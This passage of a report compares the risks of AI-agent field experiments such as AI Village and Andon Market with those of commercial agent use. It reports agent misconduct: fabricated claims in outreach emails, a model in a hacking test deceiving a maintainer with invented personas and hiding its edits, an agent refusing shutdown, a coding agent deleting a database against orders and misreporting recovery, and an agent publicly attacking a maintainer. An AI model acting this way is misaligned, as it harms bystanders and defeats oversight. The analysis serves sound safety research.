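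The formula also assumes that harm is proportional to activity, so that each agent-hour does the same damage however many came before it. This seems reasonable for small, separate mistakes, such as muddled orders to different suppliers, but less so when many mistakes reach the same people. A few hundred agent-hours scattered across the world might pass unnoticed, but if the agents spent them all writing to one small charity, they could take up a volunteer's week. Growth in use can also reduce the harm per hour, for instance if it leads shops to add checks that catch strange orders. Researchers can learn little about these effects from global totals, so they would do better to estimate how many messages or orders each recipient is likely to get.

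### Scale as a safety record

A field experiment's small share of total agent use does not reduce the harm it does, so defenders of experiments have a stronger argument if they treat commercial use as a safety record. If agents have worked for very many hours and done little damage, the average hour must be fairly safe, and a short experiment under the same conditions should be too.

If no accident occurs in n independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below about 3/n. Suppose that agents worked 40 million hours and none of them emptied a stranger's bank account. The rate of such accidents would then be below about 3 in 40 million per hour, and twenty experimental agents working forty hours each would have at most about a 1 in 17,000 chance of causing one.

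This is an estimate of the absolute risk, not of a share of total harm. It depends on people noticing and reporting accidents, and on the commercial hours including many opportunities for them. An agent without access to anyone's money cannot empty a bank account, so its hours should not count towards the record for that accident. The estimate is also very sensitive to differences in agents' permissions and safeguards. If such differences made the experimental agents a thousand times as likely to cause the accident, the upper limit on their risk would rise from 1 in 17,000 to about 6%. Defenders who rely on the commercial record therefore have to show that their agents have permissions and safeguards similar to those of the commercial agents, which a large number of users cannot establish.

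### Whether a small share still needs justifying

Critics can accept that an experiment causes a very small share of the total harm from agents and still object to the harm it causes. If commercial agents did $1 billion of damage a year, an experiment responsible for 0.1% of the total would do about $1 million. The people who lost that money could reasonably ask why the researchers had put them at risk, and the fact that other agents had cost other people a thousand times as much would not answer their question. A business can at least say that a customer wanted the work done, whereas a research group has to explain what it expected to learn and why it could not learn it with less risk to other people.

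Defenders reply that attention is limited and does more good where most of the harm is. In the same example, a product change that reduced commercial harm by 1% would save about $10 million, ten times as much as cancelling the experiment. A regulator or journalist with a month to spare should probably spend it on the product, unless the company is so unlikely to change anything that a small research group is the better target.

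The reply is much weaker as a defence of the researchers. They have little control over a large company's products, but they can limit how many strangers their own agents email. Setting that limit might take an afternoon and would draw little attention away from the larger problem.

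## Autonomy and resources in experiments and in commerce

The harm an experimental agent risks per hour, compared with other agents, depends largely on its autonomy and its resources, such as money and email accounts. Critics say researchers give their agents unusual amounts of both. Testing this claim requires knowing how much autonomy commercial agents have, and in 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how its customers use agents.

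### The parts of autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of a deployment rather than of a model, because autonomy depends on the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score two attributes of the code that runs an agent: its impact and the oversight it allows.

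An agent can have much autonomy but little power to do damage, or the reverse. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated status checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

It therefore helps to divide the critics' claim into seven parts: time without human input, breadth of goal, money, accounts and reach, lasting memory, human approval, and safeguards. A mistake can grow during a long unsupervised run. A broad goal leaves more choices to the agent, including whom to contact. The agent's money and accounts limit how large a mistake can be and whom it can harm, and memory can carry an error from one week's work into the next. Human approval and safeguards can stop a bad action before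 it affects anyone.

### How freely commercial agents work

Anthropic's February 2026 study used records from two sources. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. In its public API, through which thousands of customers connect Claude to their own software, it could see only separate tool calls, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message.

Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks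 probably contributed, and that its models could already work more independently than most users let them.

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This suits code, which a user can test and correct before anyone else relies on it, better than email, where interrupting the agent does not bring back a message it has already sent.

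Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

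Even at these percentages, many actions had little supervision. In this sample alone, about 200,000 calls had no visible safeguard and about 8,000 were irreversible. If human involvement were unrelated to reversibility, about 2,200 calls would have been irreversible with nobody involved. The true number would be lower if people check outgoing emails more carefully than file edits. It could also be higher, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

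The study covers a single provider, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Because Claude rated each call separately, the ratings could miss a series of steps that look harmless individually but together do something serious. But some customers may have had people reviewing the results in ways Anthropic could not see. Anthropic could not distinguish real work from tests, and it believes that many of the riskiest-looking actions were security evaluations. The sample may include some field experiments, since both AI Village and Andon Labs ran agents on Claude in 2025.

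Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) adds evidence on how broad users' instructions are. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and occasionally to more than 100. Even in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took only about 16 actions per prompt.

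Anthropic's Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions and leave out what Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity". The omitted use is probably the most like a field experiment, because nobody directs the agent as it works. The figures also predate OpenAI's continuously running Dots. The 45-minute figure is therefore a poor guide to agents that people leave running overnight or for days.

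### The set-up of AI Village

AI Village opened in April 2025 with four agents, which ran for two hours each weekday. Their first goal, according to the launch post, was to raise as much money for charity as they could. A little over a year later, Kozobarich counted 27 agents running for eight hours a day. The project had thus grown from 40 agent-hours a week to 1,080, roughly the weekly total of three or four of OpenAI's heaviest internal users. AI Village says in its FAQ that it may eventually run the agents around the clock.

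The agents receive a new goal every one to three weeks, usually in a single message. They have organised a park cleanup, competed to sell merchandise and tried to reduce global poverty. Every few weeks they choose their own goals. When the Village ran for 20 hours a week, its staff typically sent one to four further messages a week. Binksmith explains that the staff avoid intervening because they want to see what the agents do by themselves.

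The staff sent one message for every four to ten hours of running time, counting the message that sets the goal. Even four hours is about five times as long as the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code and more than 300 times as long as the median turn. The comparison is rough because a Claude Code turn also ends when the agent completes its task, whereas the Village's program keeps prompting its agents until the day's session ends.

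Each agent has its own Google and GitHub accounts and its own Linux computer, on which it can install any application. The agents can publish websites, and some have joined Twitter, Substack and Printful, a service that makes merchandise to order. Binksmith's list of what the agents receive includes no payment card or bank account. The project's budget, about $10,000 a month at the time, paid for computing and infrastructure.

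After every 40 actions, the program prompts an agent to write notes for later use. These notes remain indefinitely, even when the goal changes. Kozobarich found that repeated summarising can remove the doubts about a claim, so that an agent later treats a guess as fact. Other agents may then build on that guess.

The Village has become stricter about contact with strangers. In November 2025, according to a summary Claude wrote for AI Digest, the agents sent more than 120 marketing emails for a puzzle game they were building. Agents must now request approval before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people, and the staff approve only messages that should substantially benefit the recipient. The staff introduced this rule after seeing that agents often overestimated how much recipients would value their messages.

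The rule does not cover replies to people who wrote first, or messages to AI agents outside the Village. It also seems to rely on the agents obeying it. When the staff refuse a request, the program tells the agent not to send the message, but Binksmith mentions no technical block on sending it.

Until August 2025, anyone watching the Village could write in the agents' chat, and some viewers trolled the agents or sent them on random quests. Closing the chat to viewers made the agents more autonomous by reducing human input, but it probably also made them safer by removing an easy way for outsiders to misuse them.

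### The set-up of Andon Market

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, has much more to spend. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs took out a three-year lease, told the agent to run a profitable shop there, and gave it a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and internet access. According to blooloop, Luna also has an email address and a phone number, and can see through the shop's security cameras.

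Luna commissioned a mural and hired tradespeople to fit out the shop, then advertised for permanent staff on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Andon Labs is their legal employer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the general design of the company's shops and cafés as a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Businesses already use AI for some of these jobs, but few are likely to put one system in charge of all of them.

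Andon Labs' publicity makes the shop seem more independent than it is. Its Y Combinator profile advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and Lichtenberg reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune's Kristin Stoller that AI agents now run real businesses with no human decision-makers. However, Luna's answers in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* indicate that Andon Labs staff must approve large purchases, policy changes and new opening hours.

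The shop's first dismissal also involved more human direction than the publicity suggests. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs staff told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. The Next Web concludes that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. That is probably an overstatement, unless the original instruction to open a profitable store counts as the prompt for everything since.

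Luna appears to have much more freedom in routine decisions. According to Luna, in *On Running a Real Business*, nobody gave prior approval that week when it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made deals to sell local art, or changed the staff schedule. The model's own account is weak evidence. Before the Sherwood News interview, the shop's phone system told the reporter to expect a return call, but Luna's later answers indicated that it could not make outgoing calls. Still, the account is plausible, because a person who approved every order and price would be running much of the shop.

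Andon Labs' later experiments gave agents more independence. Its fifteen online businesses ran without human help for 77 hours, about a hundred times as long as the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code.

### The two sides compared

The table compares the two experiments with typical commercial use, for which it relies on Anthropic's figures.

| Part | Typical commercial use | AI Village | Andon Market |
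|---|---|---|---|
| Time without human input | Median turn of 45 seconds in Claude Code; 99.9th percentile about 45 minutes | One staff message per 4 to 10 hours of running time | Works day and night; staff step in at times |
| Breadth of goal | People make about 70% of planning decisions in Claude Code | One broad goal every one to three weeks, sometimes self-chosen | Open a store and make a profit |
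| Money | Depends on the customer | No card or bank account in the standard set-up | $100,000 and a corporate card |
| Accounts and reach | Nearly half of API actions are for software work; 0.8% of all API actions appear irreversible | Own computer, email, code storage and websites | Email, phone, cameras, suppliers and hiring |
| Lasting memory | Not part of Anthropic's measurements | Notes kept from one goal to the next | Stored memory that the agent can search |
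| Human approval | A person involved in at most about 73% of API actions | Required before first contact with people, but not for replies | Required for major decisions, but apparently not for most daily ones |
| Safeguards | At least one for about 80% of API actions | Publicly available models, with the rule on contacting people | Publicly available model, with staff monitoring |

Both experiments give agents more freedom than typical commercial use does. Their goals are much broader, and the Village's agents work far longer between human messages. Andon Market also stands out for its budget and power to hire.

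The experiments are less unusual in their safeguards. AISI switched off the developers' filters for its hacking tests, but AI Village uses the same models as public chatbots, and Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model. These models' trained refusals seem to work in Andon Labs' experiments too. In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, an agent called Vendo refused to obtain firearms or marijuana, and rejected a forged letter claiming official approval for a request. Lichtenberg also reports that Vendo refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. An operator would normally shut an agent down by stopping the program, which does not require the agent's agreement.

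The large differences in time and breadth do not imply equally large differences in harm. A Village agent that spends four hours on a useless spreadsheet wastes only the project's money. Strangers are at risk when an agent contacts them, publishes something or spends money, and the Village's approval rule covers much of that activity. Andon Market gives its agent more freedom to do these things because a shop has to order goods and answer customers every day. The claim about unusual freedom is therefore more serious for Andon Market, even though it has one lead agent and the Village has 27.

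### Commercial agents with as much freedom

Some commercial agents are much freer than most, so typical use is only one possible comparison. In Anthropic's API sample, agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy, and agents that automatically sent meeting reminders scored 7.6. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. It found few groups of actions that scored high on both autonomy and risk. However, its method excluded groups with too few customers or actions, so an unusual business that gave an agent Luna's powers would probably not have appeared in the results.

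Even if such uses are rare, they may outnumber the experiments. By a rough estimate, OpenAI's agents work 40 million hours a week. If they had as much freedom as the agents in AI Village for only one hour in 10,000, that would be 4,000 hours a week, nearly four times the Village's total.

The true share could be much smaller, because a commercial agent would have to be as free as the experimental agents in several respects at once. A trading agent may run for days with real money, but its goal is narrow and it doesn't need to write to anyone. A coding agent may work all night, but only on its owner's computer. AI Village combines broad goals, long runs, lasting memory and accounts on outside services, and Andon Market adds a large budget.

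Private use of OpenClaw may come closest to the experiments in autonomy and resources. By default, an OpenClaw agent can access its owner's files and passwords. The Village's agents have less access, because they use accounts created for them, which contain nobody's private correspondence. An OpenClaw agent with access to its owner's email could disclose years of messages or write to the owner's friends in the owner's name. Its goal may still be narrower than Luna's, and few private owners are likely to give it $100,000.

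These examples show that researchers are not the only ones who give agents this much freedom, but they do not establish that the freedom is safe. To argue that it is, defenders need a record of how such agents have behaved, and that record is much smaller than the record of all commercial use. Suppose the 4,000 comparable hours passed without a certain kind of accident. By the same 3/n rule that applies to the full commercial record, the accident rate would be below about 3 in 4,000 per hour. At that upper limit, the Village's 1,080 weekly hours would produce an accident in most weeks. A full year of comparable use without such an accident would lower the Village's limit to about one accident every 64 weeks.

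Private owners who keep no logs may give their agents the most freedom, and they are among the least likely to report an accident. A lack of reported accidents would therefore be weak evidence that these agents are safe.

### Logging and review

Experimenters often watch their agents more closely than ordinary users do, which could offset some of the extra freedom. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the supervision of seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. Staff monitored almost every customer interaction. Other language models read short stretches of the agents' activity and reported obvious problems as they arose, and a reasoning model occasionally reviewed the longer record for problems that developed slowly.

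A person also reviewed at least some outgoing email. In one case, a customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to propose a licensing deal, but the message failed the review and was never delivered. If a private agent with permission to send email unaided had written the same message, no one would have checked it first.

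Requiring approval before an agent acts can prevent harm, and live monitoring can stop harm from spreading. Reading a transcript a month later can make the next run safer, but it doesn't help anyone the agent has already affected. How well an experiment's logs work as a safeguard therefore depends on how soon someone reads them and whether that person can stop the agent.

Close supervision also becomes harder as a project grows. Andon Labs noted that it could follow customers' conversations by hand because its network was still small, and that its monitoring models often lacked the context to tell whether an agent was truthful. A public shop and fifteen online businesses involve many more people. AI Village broadcasts the work of its 27 agents and has given researchers more than a year of transcripts, yet Binksmith acknowledges that the staff miss much of what happens.

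Experimenters may also have a reason not to intervene when they do see a problem. A customer whose agent misunderstands a task usually wants to stop it at once, because the customer is paying for the work, but a researcher may learn more by letting the mistake continue. Binksmith writes that when the Village's agents depart from their goal, the staff often leave them alone to see how far they will go. This is reasonable while the agents are only filling a spreadsheet, but if they are writing to strangers, the research benefits from the delay while any harm falls on the strangers.

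Many ordinary users supervise their agents. Experienced Claude Code users who switch off step-by-step approval still interrupt about one turn in eleven, and businesses can keep logs and restrict permissions just as research groups can. The experimenters' advantage is therefore clearest over private owners who leave an agent running unwatched, and less certain over businesses that check their agents' work.

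Review offsets more of an agent's extra freedom when it stops a larger share of harmful actions. If an experimental agent were ten times as likely as a commercial one to draft a harmful message, staff would have to stop nine in ten of those drafts to reduce the harm to the level of an unreviewed commercial agent. The Village could estimate the share its staff stop from its records by counting the requests staff refused, the messages agents sent anyway, and the approved messages that drew complaints.

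## What has gone wrong in experiments and in ordinary use

AI Village adopted its rule on contacting strangers after its agents sent two rounds of emails in late 2025. The emails are probably the best-documented case of a field experiment bothering people who had no part in it, because the project publishes its transcripts and several recipients complained.

### AI Village's emails

That autumn, the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty, and one agent built an online tool to check whether people qualified for benefits. Another goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails promoting the tool and the game to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky found in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained errors. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached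 anyone.

The errors grew as the agents repeated them. Heifer International, the only charity that replied, refused twice. One agent took a polite refusal as proof that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents so. Agents then told other charities that Heifer found the tool valuable or was deploying it globally. Their emails about the game were mostly accurate at first, but after five or ten messages the agents started to make things up, including testimonials from teachers. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all of them truthful.

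Besides wasting time, these emails could have led a charity that believed the claims about Heifer to send poor families to a tool that no charity had checked. Nobody seems to have acted on the claims. Most of the emails were never read, but only because they happened to go to invented addresses, not because of a safeguard.

On December 22, the staff asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that it was welcome. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a Claude-written summary that may contain mistakes, says the agents had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day. It mentions one confirmed warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business. The agents had carefully verified that each email was sent, but this did not show that the recipient welcomed it.

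On Christmas morning, one agent emailed thanks to three famous programmers, Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike, within half an hour. Pike's furious public post made the episode widely known. Van Rossum replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, told the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". The agents had also learned to find email addresses that people's online profiles hide, so some recipients lost a little privacy as well as time.

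AI Digest lists 19 hours for this goal, apparently the time the Village was running. With ten agents, that is up to 190 agent-hours, or roughly one act of kindness per agent-hour. If every message slightly annoyed its recipient, the rate would be close to one annoyance an hour, which was a thousand times the commercial average in the earlier illustration. The three known complaints alone amount to about one per 60 agent-hours. The true rate is probably higher than that, because most people delete an unwanted email without replying, but lower than one an hour, because some of the acts were messages to other agents.

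In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), Willison objects to letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review, rather than to the agents' mistakes. Willison argues that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time, and also criticises signing the emails with the model's name, because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

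Adam Binksmith, the Village's co-founder, replied that the time wasted was probably "pretty minimal", but conceded that the staff should have acted sooner, when the agents began emailing charities. The staff then told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and on December 26 they also ruled out unsolicited code contributions and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Village's current approval rule is a looser version of that ban. Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy compared with disabling the accounts, but later accepted that some instruction was necessary, because an agent with free use of a computer could open another email account.

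Binksmith's estimate of the wasted time seems right, but it does not answer Willison's objection, which would apply even to a single email. The timing is harder to defend, because Tekofsky's account of the autumn emails appeared on November 21, and a month later the staff set a goal that practically invited more of them. They had read the transcripts and seen the problem by then, but another group of people still received emails.

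Researchers had exposed strangers to machine-written text before. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond*, which sympathises with Pike, says that more than forty years ago he designed a program whose posts fooled many readers of Usenet, an early discussion network. Unlike the Village's agents, which looked up individuals and wrote to them, that program posted to a public newsgroup.

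### The UK institute's hacking test

The most serious known misconduct by agents under study occurred in AISI's July 2026 hacking exercise, the contained evaluation run with internet access and without the developers' filters. AISI later identified 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
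|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented people to press one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also tried to get strangers and other people's AI systems to run malicious code. Semafor points out that earlier intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had involved no obvious attempt to con people.

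The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

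AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and to a faulty prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents in other runs overstepped despite having correct instructions. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with safety training did not need to be told. It admits that it was slow to revisit its judgement on internet access.

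### What the October investigations added

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on October 23. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but less often.

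If the model had sincerely believed that its targets weren't real, the incident would be less worrying as evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real. These experiments make that explanation hard to accept. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that nothing around it is real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports on the company's replays of the original run under controlled conditions. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays. When researchers added remarks about the risk to real people to the model's earlier reasoning, the share fell to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped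 on its own in only 2% of cases, rising to 5% when it was given information that the developers were real and the approach was wrong.

These figures suggest that a warning before an agent's first harmful step is much more useful than one given later. AI Village's staff sometimes let an agent that has strayed from its task continue, to see how far it will go, and the figures are a reason not to do this. It was probably safe enough with the models of 2025. With a model like Mythos 5, a message in the chat would often fail, so the staff might have to stop the program.

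In the same replays, Anthropic's newer models began attacks in 0% to 13% of attempts. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models detecting that they are in a test. If the models are detecting the test, the low rates may not hold when an agent manages a real shop or inbox.

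Other simulations gave less reassuring results. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1, one of the newer models, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The problem therefore may not be limited to one model that its developer has since replaced.

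Anthropic says that the protections on its commercial systems would have flagged what Mythos 5 did. This is reassuring about Fable 5, the version on general sale. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to invited partners for defensive security work, without Fable 5's filters. The lack of filters, one of the test's most unusual features, is therefore also present in some commercial use. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The partners' agents may behave better, or they may have easier tasks and tighter permissions.

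### Other evaluations that reached real systems

AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, but in other cases the testers did not know a connection existed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

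Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Although the company had complete logs and a strong reason to look, it did not discover the fourth case, a break-in in January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

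In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was also a contained evaluation that failed, so it should not be counted as a field experiment.

### Incidents in commercial and private use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep customers' live databases separate from those used in development.

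False reports of this kind also occur in experiments. Shapira and colleagues saw agents report that they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. One agent, asked to protect a secret but lacking a tool to delete the email, disabled its email program instead. Because the same failure occurs with both researchers and paying customers, the models are a more likely cause than anything specific to experiments.

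It can be hard to decide whether to count an incident as an agent's accident or as human error, as a case at Amazon shows. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed its staff for setting the access permissions too broadly, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Both accounts may be accurate.

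The closest parallel to the Village's emails comes from private use. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. As Anthropic (2026) recounts, the agent then published a personal attack on Shambaugh to force him to reverse his decision. This harmed him more than an unwanted thank-you note would have, because a public accusation can turn up whenever someone searches for his name.

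The agent's anonymous owner later came forward, denied having ordered the attack, and described the project as a social experiment. It still fits this report's definition of a hobby release, because the owner was not running a study and barely watched the agent. Critics could fairly answer that an owner who releases an agent to see what it will do acts much like a field experimenter, only with less care. The case is therefore weak evidence about ordinary commercial deployment, though it is better evidence that some privately run agents do worse things than the Village's have done.

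### Why the rates cannot be compared

AISI's 8.2% is too imprecise for a close comparison with a figure for commercial agents. If the 122 runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.5% to 14.4%. But they were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, and several runs shared the faulty prompt. Related runs provide less information than independent ones. If these 122 provided only as much information as 40 independent runs, the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 21%.

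The percentage also depends on which models AISI tested. It would have been 21% with Mythos 5 alone and 1.3%, or one run in 79, without Mythos 5. None of these figures estimates what happens when the filters are on and the agent has an ordinary job.

The choice of denominator can matter even more. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its widest search covered four intrusions in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the models had behaved no better. Most of the added transcripts gave Claude little opportunity to break into anything, and only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to review them further.

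For commercial agents, the equivalent figures are not public. Estimating how often coding agents delete live databases would require the number of sessions in which an agent had permission to do so and the number of deletions that followed, including those that customers quietly repaired. Developers do publish test results. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic safety document, reports that on a test of destructive actions, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%. These are not rates in real use either, but they differ thirtyfold among three models from one developer, so even a good commercial figure would soon be out of date. A low score on one test is also weak evidence about other dangers, since Mythos 5, a later model in the same line as Mythos Preview, behaved worst in AISI's exercise.

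The incidents also became public in different ways.

| Incident | Who brought it to public notice | Amount of activity behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village emails | Project staff in autumn, a recipient at Christmas | Available from public transcripts |
| AISI hacking test | AISI | 122 runs |
| Four Claude intrusions | Anthropic | About 141,000 transcripts, later 481 million |
| Replit deletion | The customer | Unpublished |
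| Amazon interruption | A newspaper | Unpublished |
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | The maintainer | Unknown |

In the first three cases, the people running the study disclosed much of what went wrong, and outsiders can see roughly how much activity produced those problems. In the other three, disclosure depended on someone else. Lemkin was posting about the app almost daily to a large audience, and a customer without that audience might have restored the data and told nobody. Research groups can also search their past records, as AISI has done with about 40,000 old transcripts.

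Unequal disclosure can badly distort a comparison. Suppose researchers had ten accidents and disclosed nine, while commercial users had 9,000 and one in a thousand became public. Newspapers would report nine of each, so experiments would seem to cause as many accidents as commercial use, when they had caused only about one in 900 of the total. Experiments could still be more dangerous per hour of activity, because commercial use is so much larger.

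Counting incidents also treats them as equal. The harms from three hundred clumsy emails, a database that its owner recovered and a failed attempt to spread malicious code have no common unit. Converting them to money would help with the emails and the database, but almost all the expected harm from the malicious code comes from what would have happened if the maintainer had approved it.

### What the record supports

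Defenders can say that the known harm from field experiments has been slight, mostly wasted time, irritation and some false claims that few people read. They can add that the attempts to plant malicious code came from a contained evaluation with its filters off, and that agents outside research have done more harm than the agents that sent thank-you notes. But they can't claim that an hour of a field experiment is as safe as an hour of commercial use, because nobody knows how often commercial agents cause harm.

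The Replit deletion mainly hurt a customer who had chosen to use the agent and could have restricted its access. As critics rightly point out, the people who received the Village's emails and the maintainers in the AISI case had made no such choice. Because many field experiments depend on contact with outsiders, bystanders are likely to bear a larger share of any harm, though this doesn't settle who is responsible for it.

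Critics also have some reason to cite the AISI incident, though 8.2% does not measure the danger of a field experiment. AISI's agents had a live connection, a difficult goal and a long run with nobody approving each step, as do the agents in many field experiments. But AISI's agents also ran with hacking filters disabled, which is unusual in field experiments, and those experiments have mostly used models less capable of this kind of attack than Mythos 5. A research group that gave a similarly capable model an open-ended goal could not assume it would do as little harm as the agents in earlier experiments.

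That record is also short. Suppose AI Village averaged 300 agent-hours a week over its first 80 weeks, and its agents caused no serious harm to a stranger in those 24,000 hours. The 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of about one such accident per 8,000 hours. At the Village's later pace of 1,080 agent-hours a week, that limit would still allow a serious accident about every seven weeks.

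## Unreleased models and rare severe outcomes

AI Village's short record comes from publicly available models, which customers were running for far more hours. Comparing an experiment with commercial use is much less reassuring when the experiment uses a model or set-up that no customer has. The comparison is also weak evidence about events so rare that they may not have happened yet, even if those events make up most of the expected harm.

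### Models and set-ups without customers

If a developer lends researchers a model three months before its release, no customers are using it yet, so the experiment accounts for all of the model's agent-hours outside the company in the share-of-harm formula. The previous model's record is still useful evidence if the new one behaves similarly, but researchers often want to study a new model because they expect it to behave differently. The unreleased model may also be less restrained than the released version, since OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

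A model already on sale can lack a baseline too, if researchers change how it runs. AISI says the filters-off configurations in its July hacking exercise were not commercially available. The number of agents also matters. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI sometimes uses larger set-ups in research than at release, such as the 10,000 agents it assigned to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Commercial use by customers who each run a few agents provides little evidence about what hundreds would do together in a public experiment.

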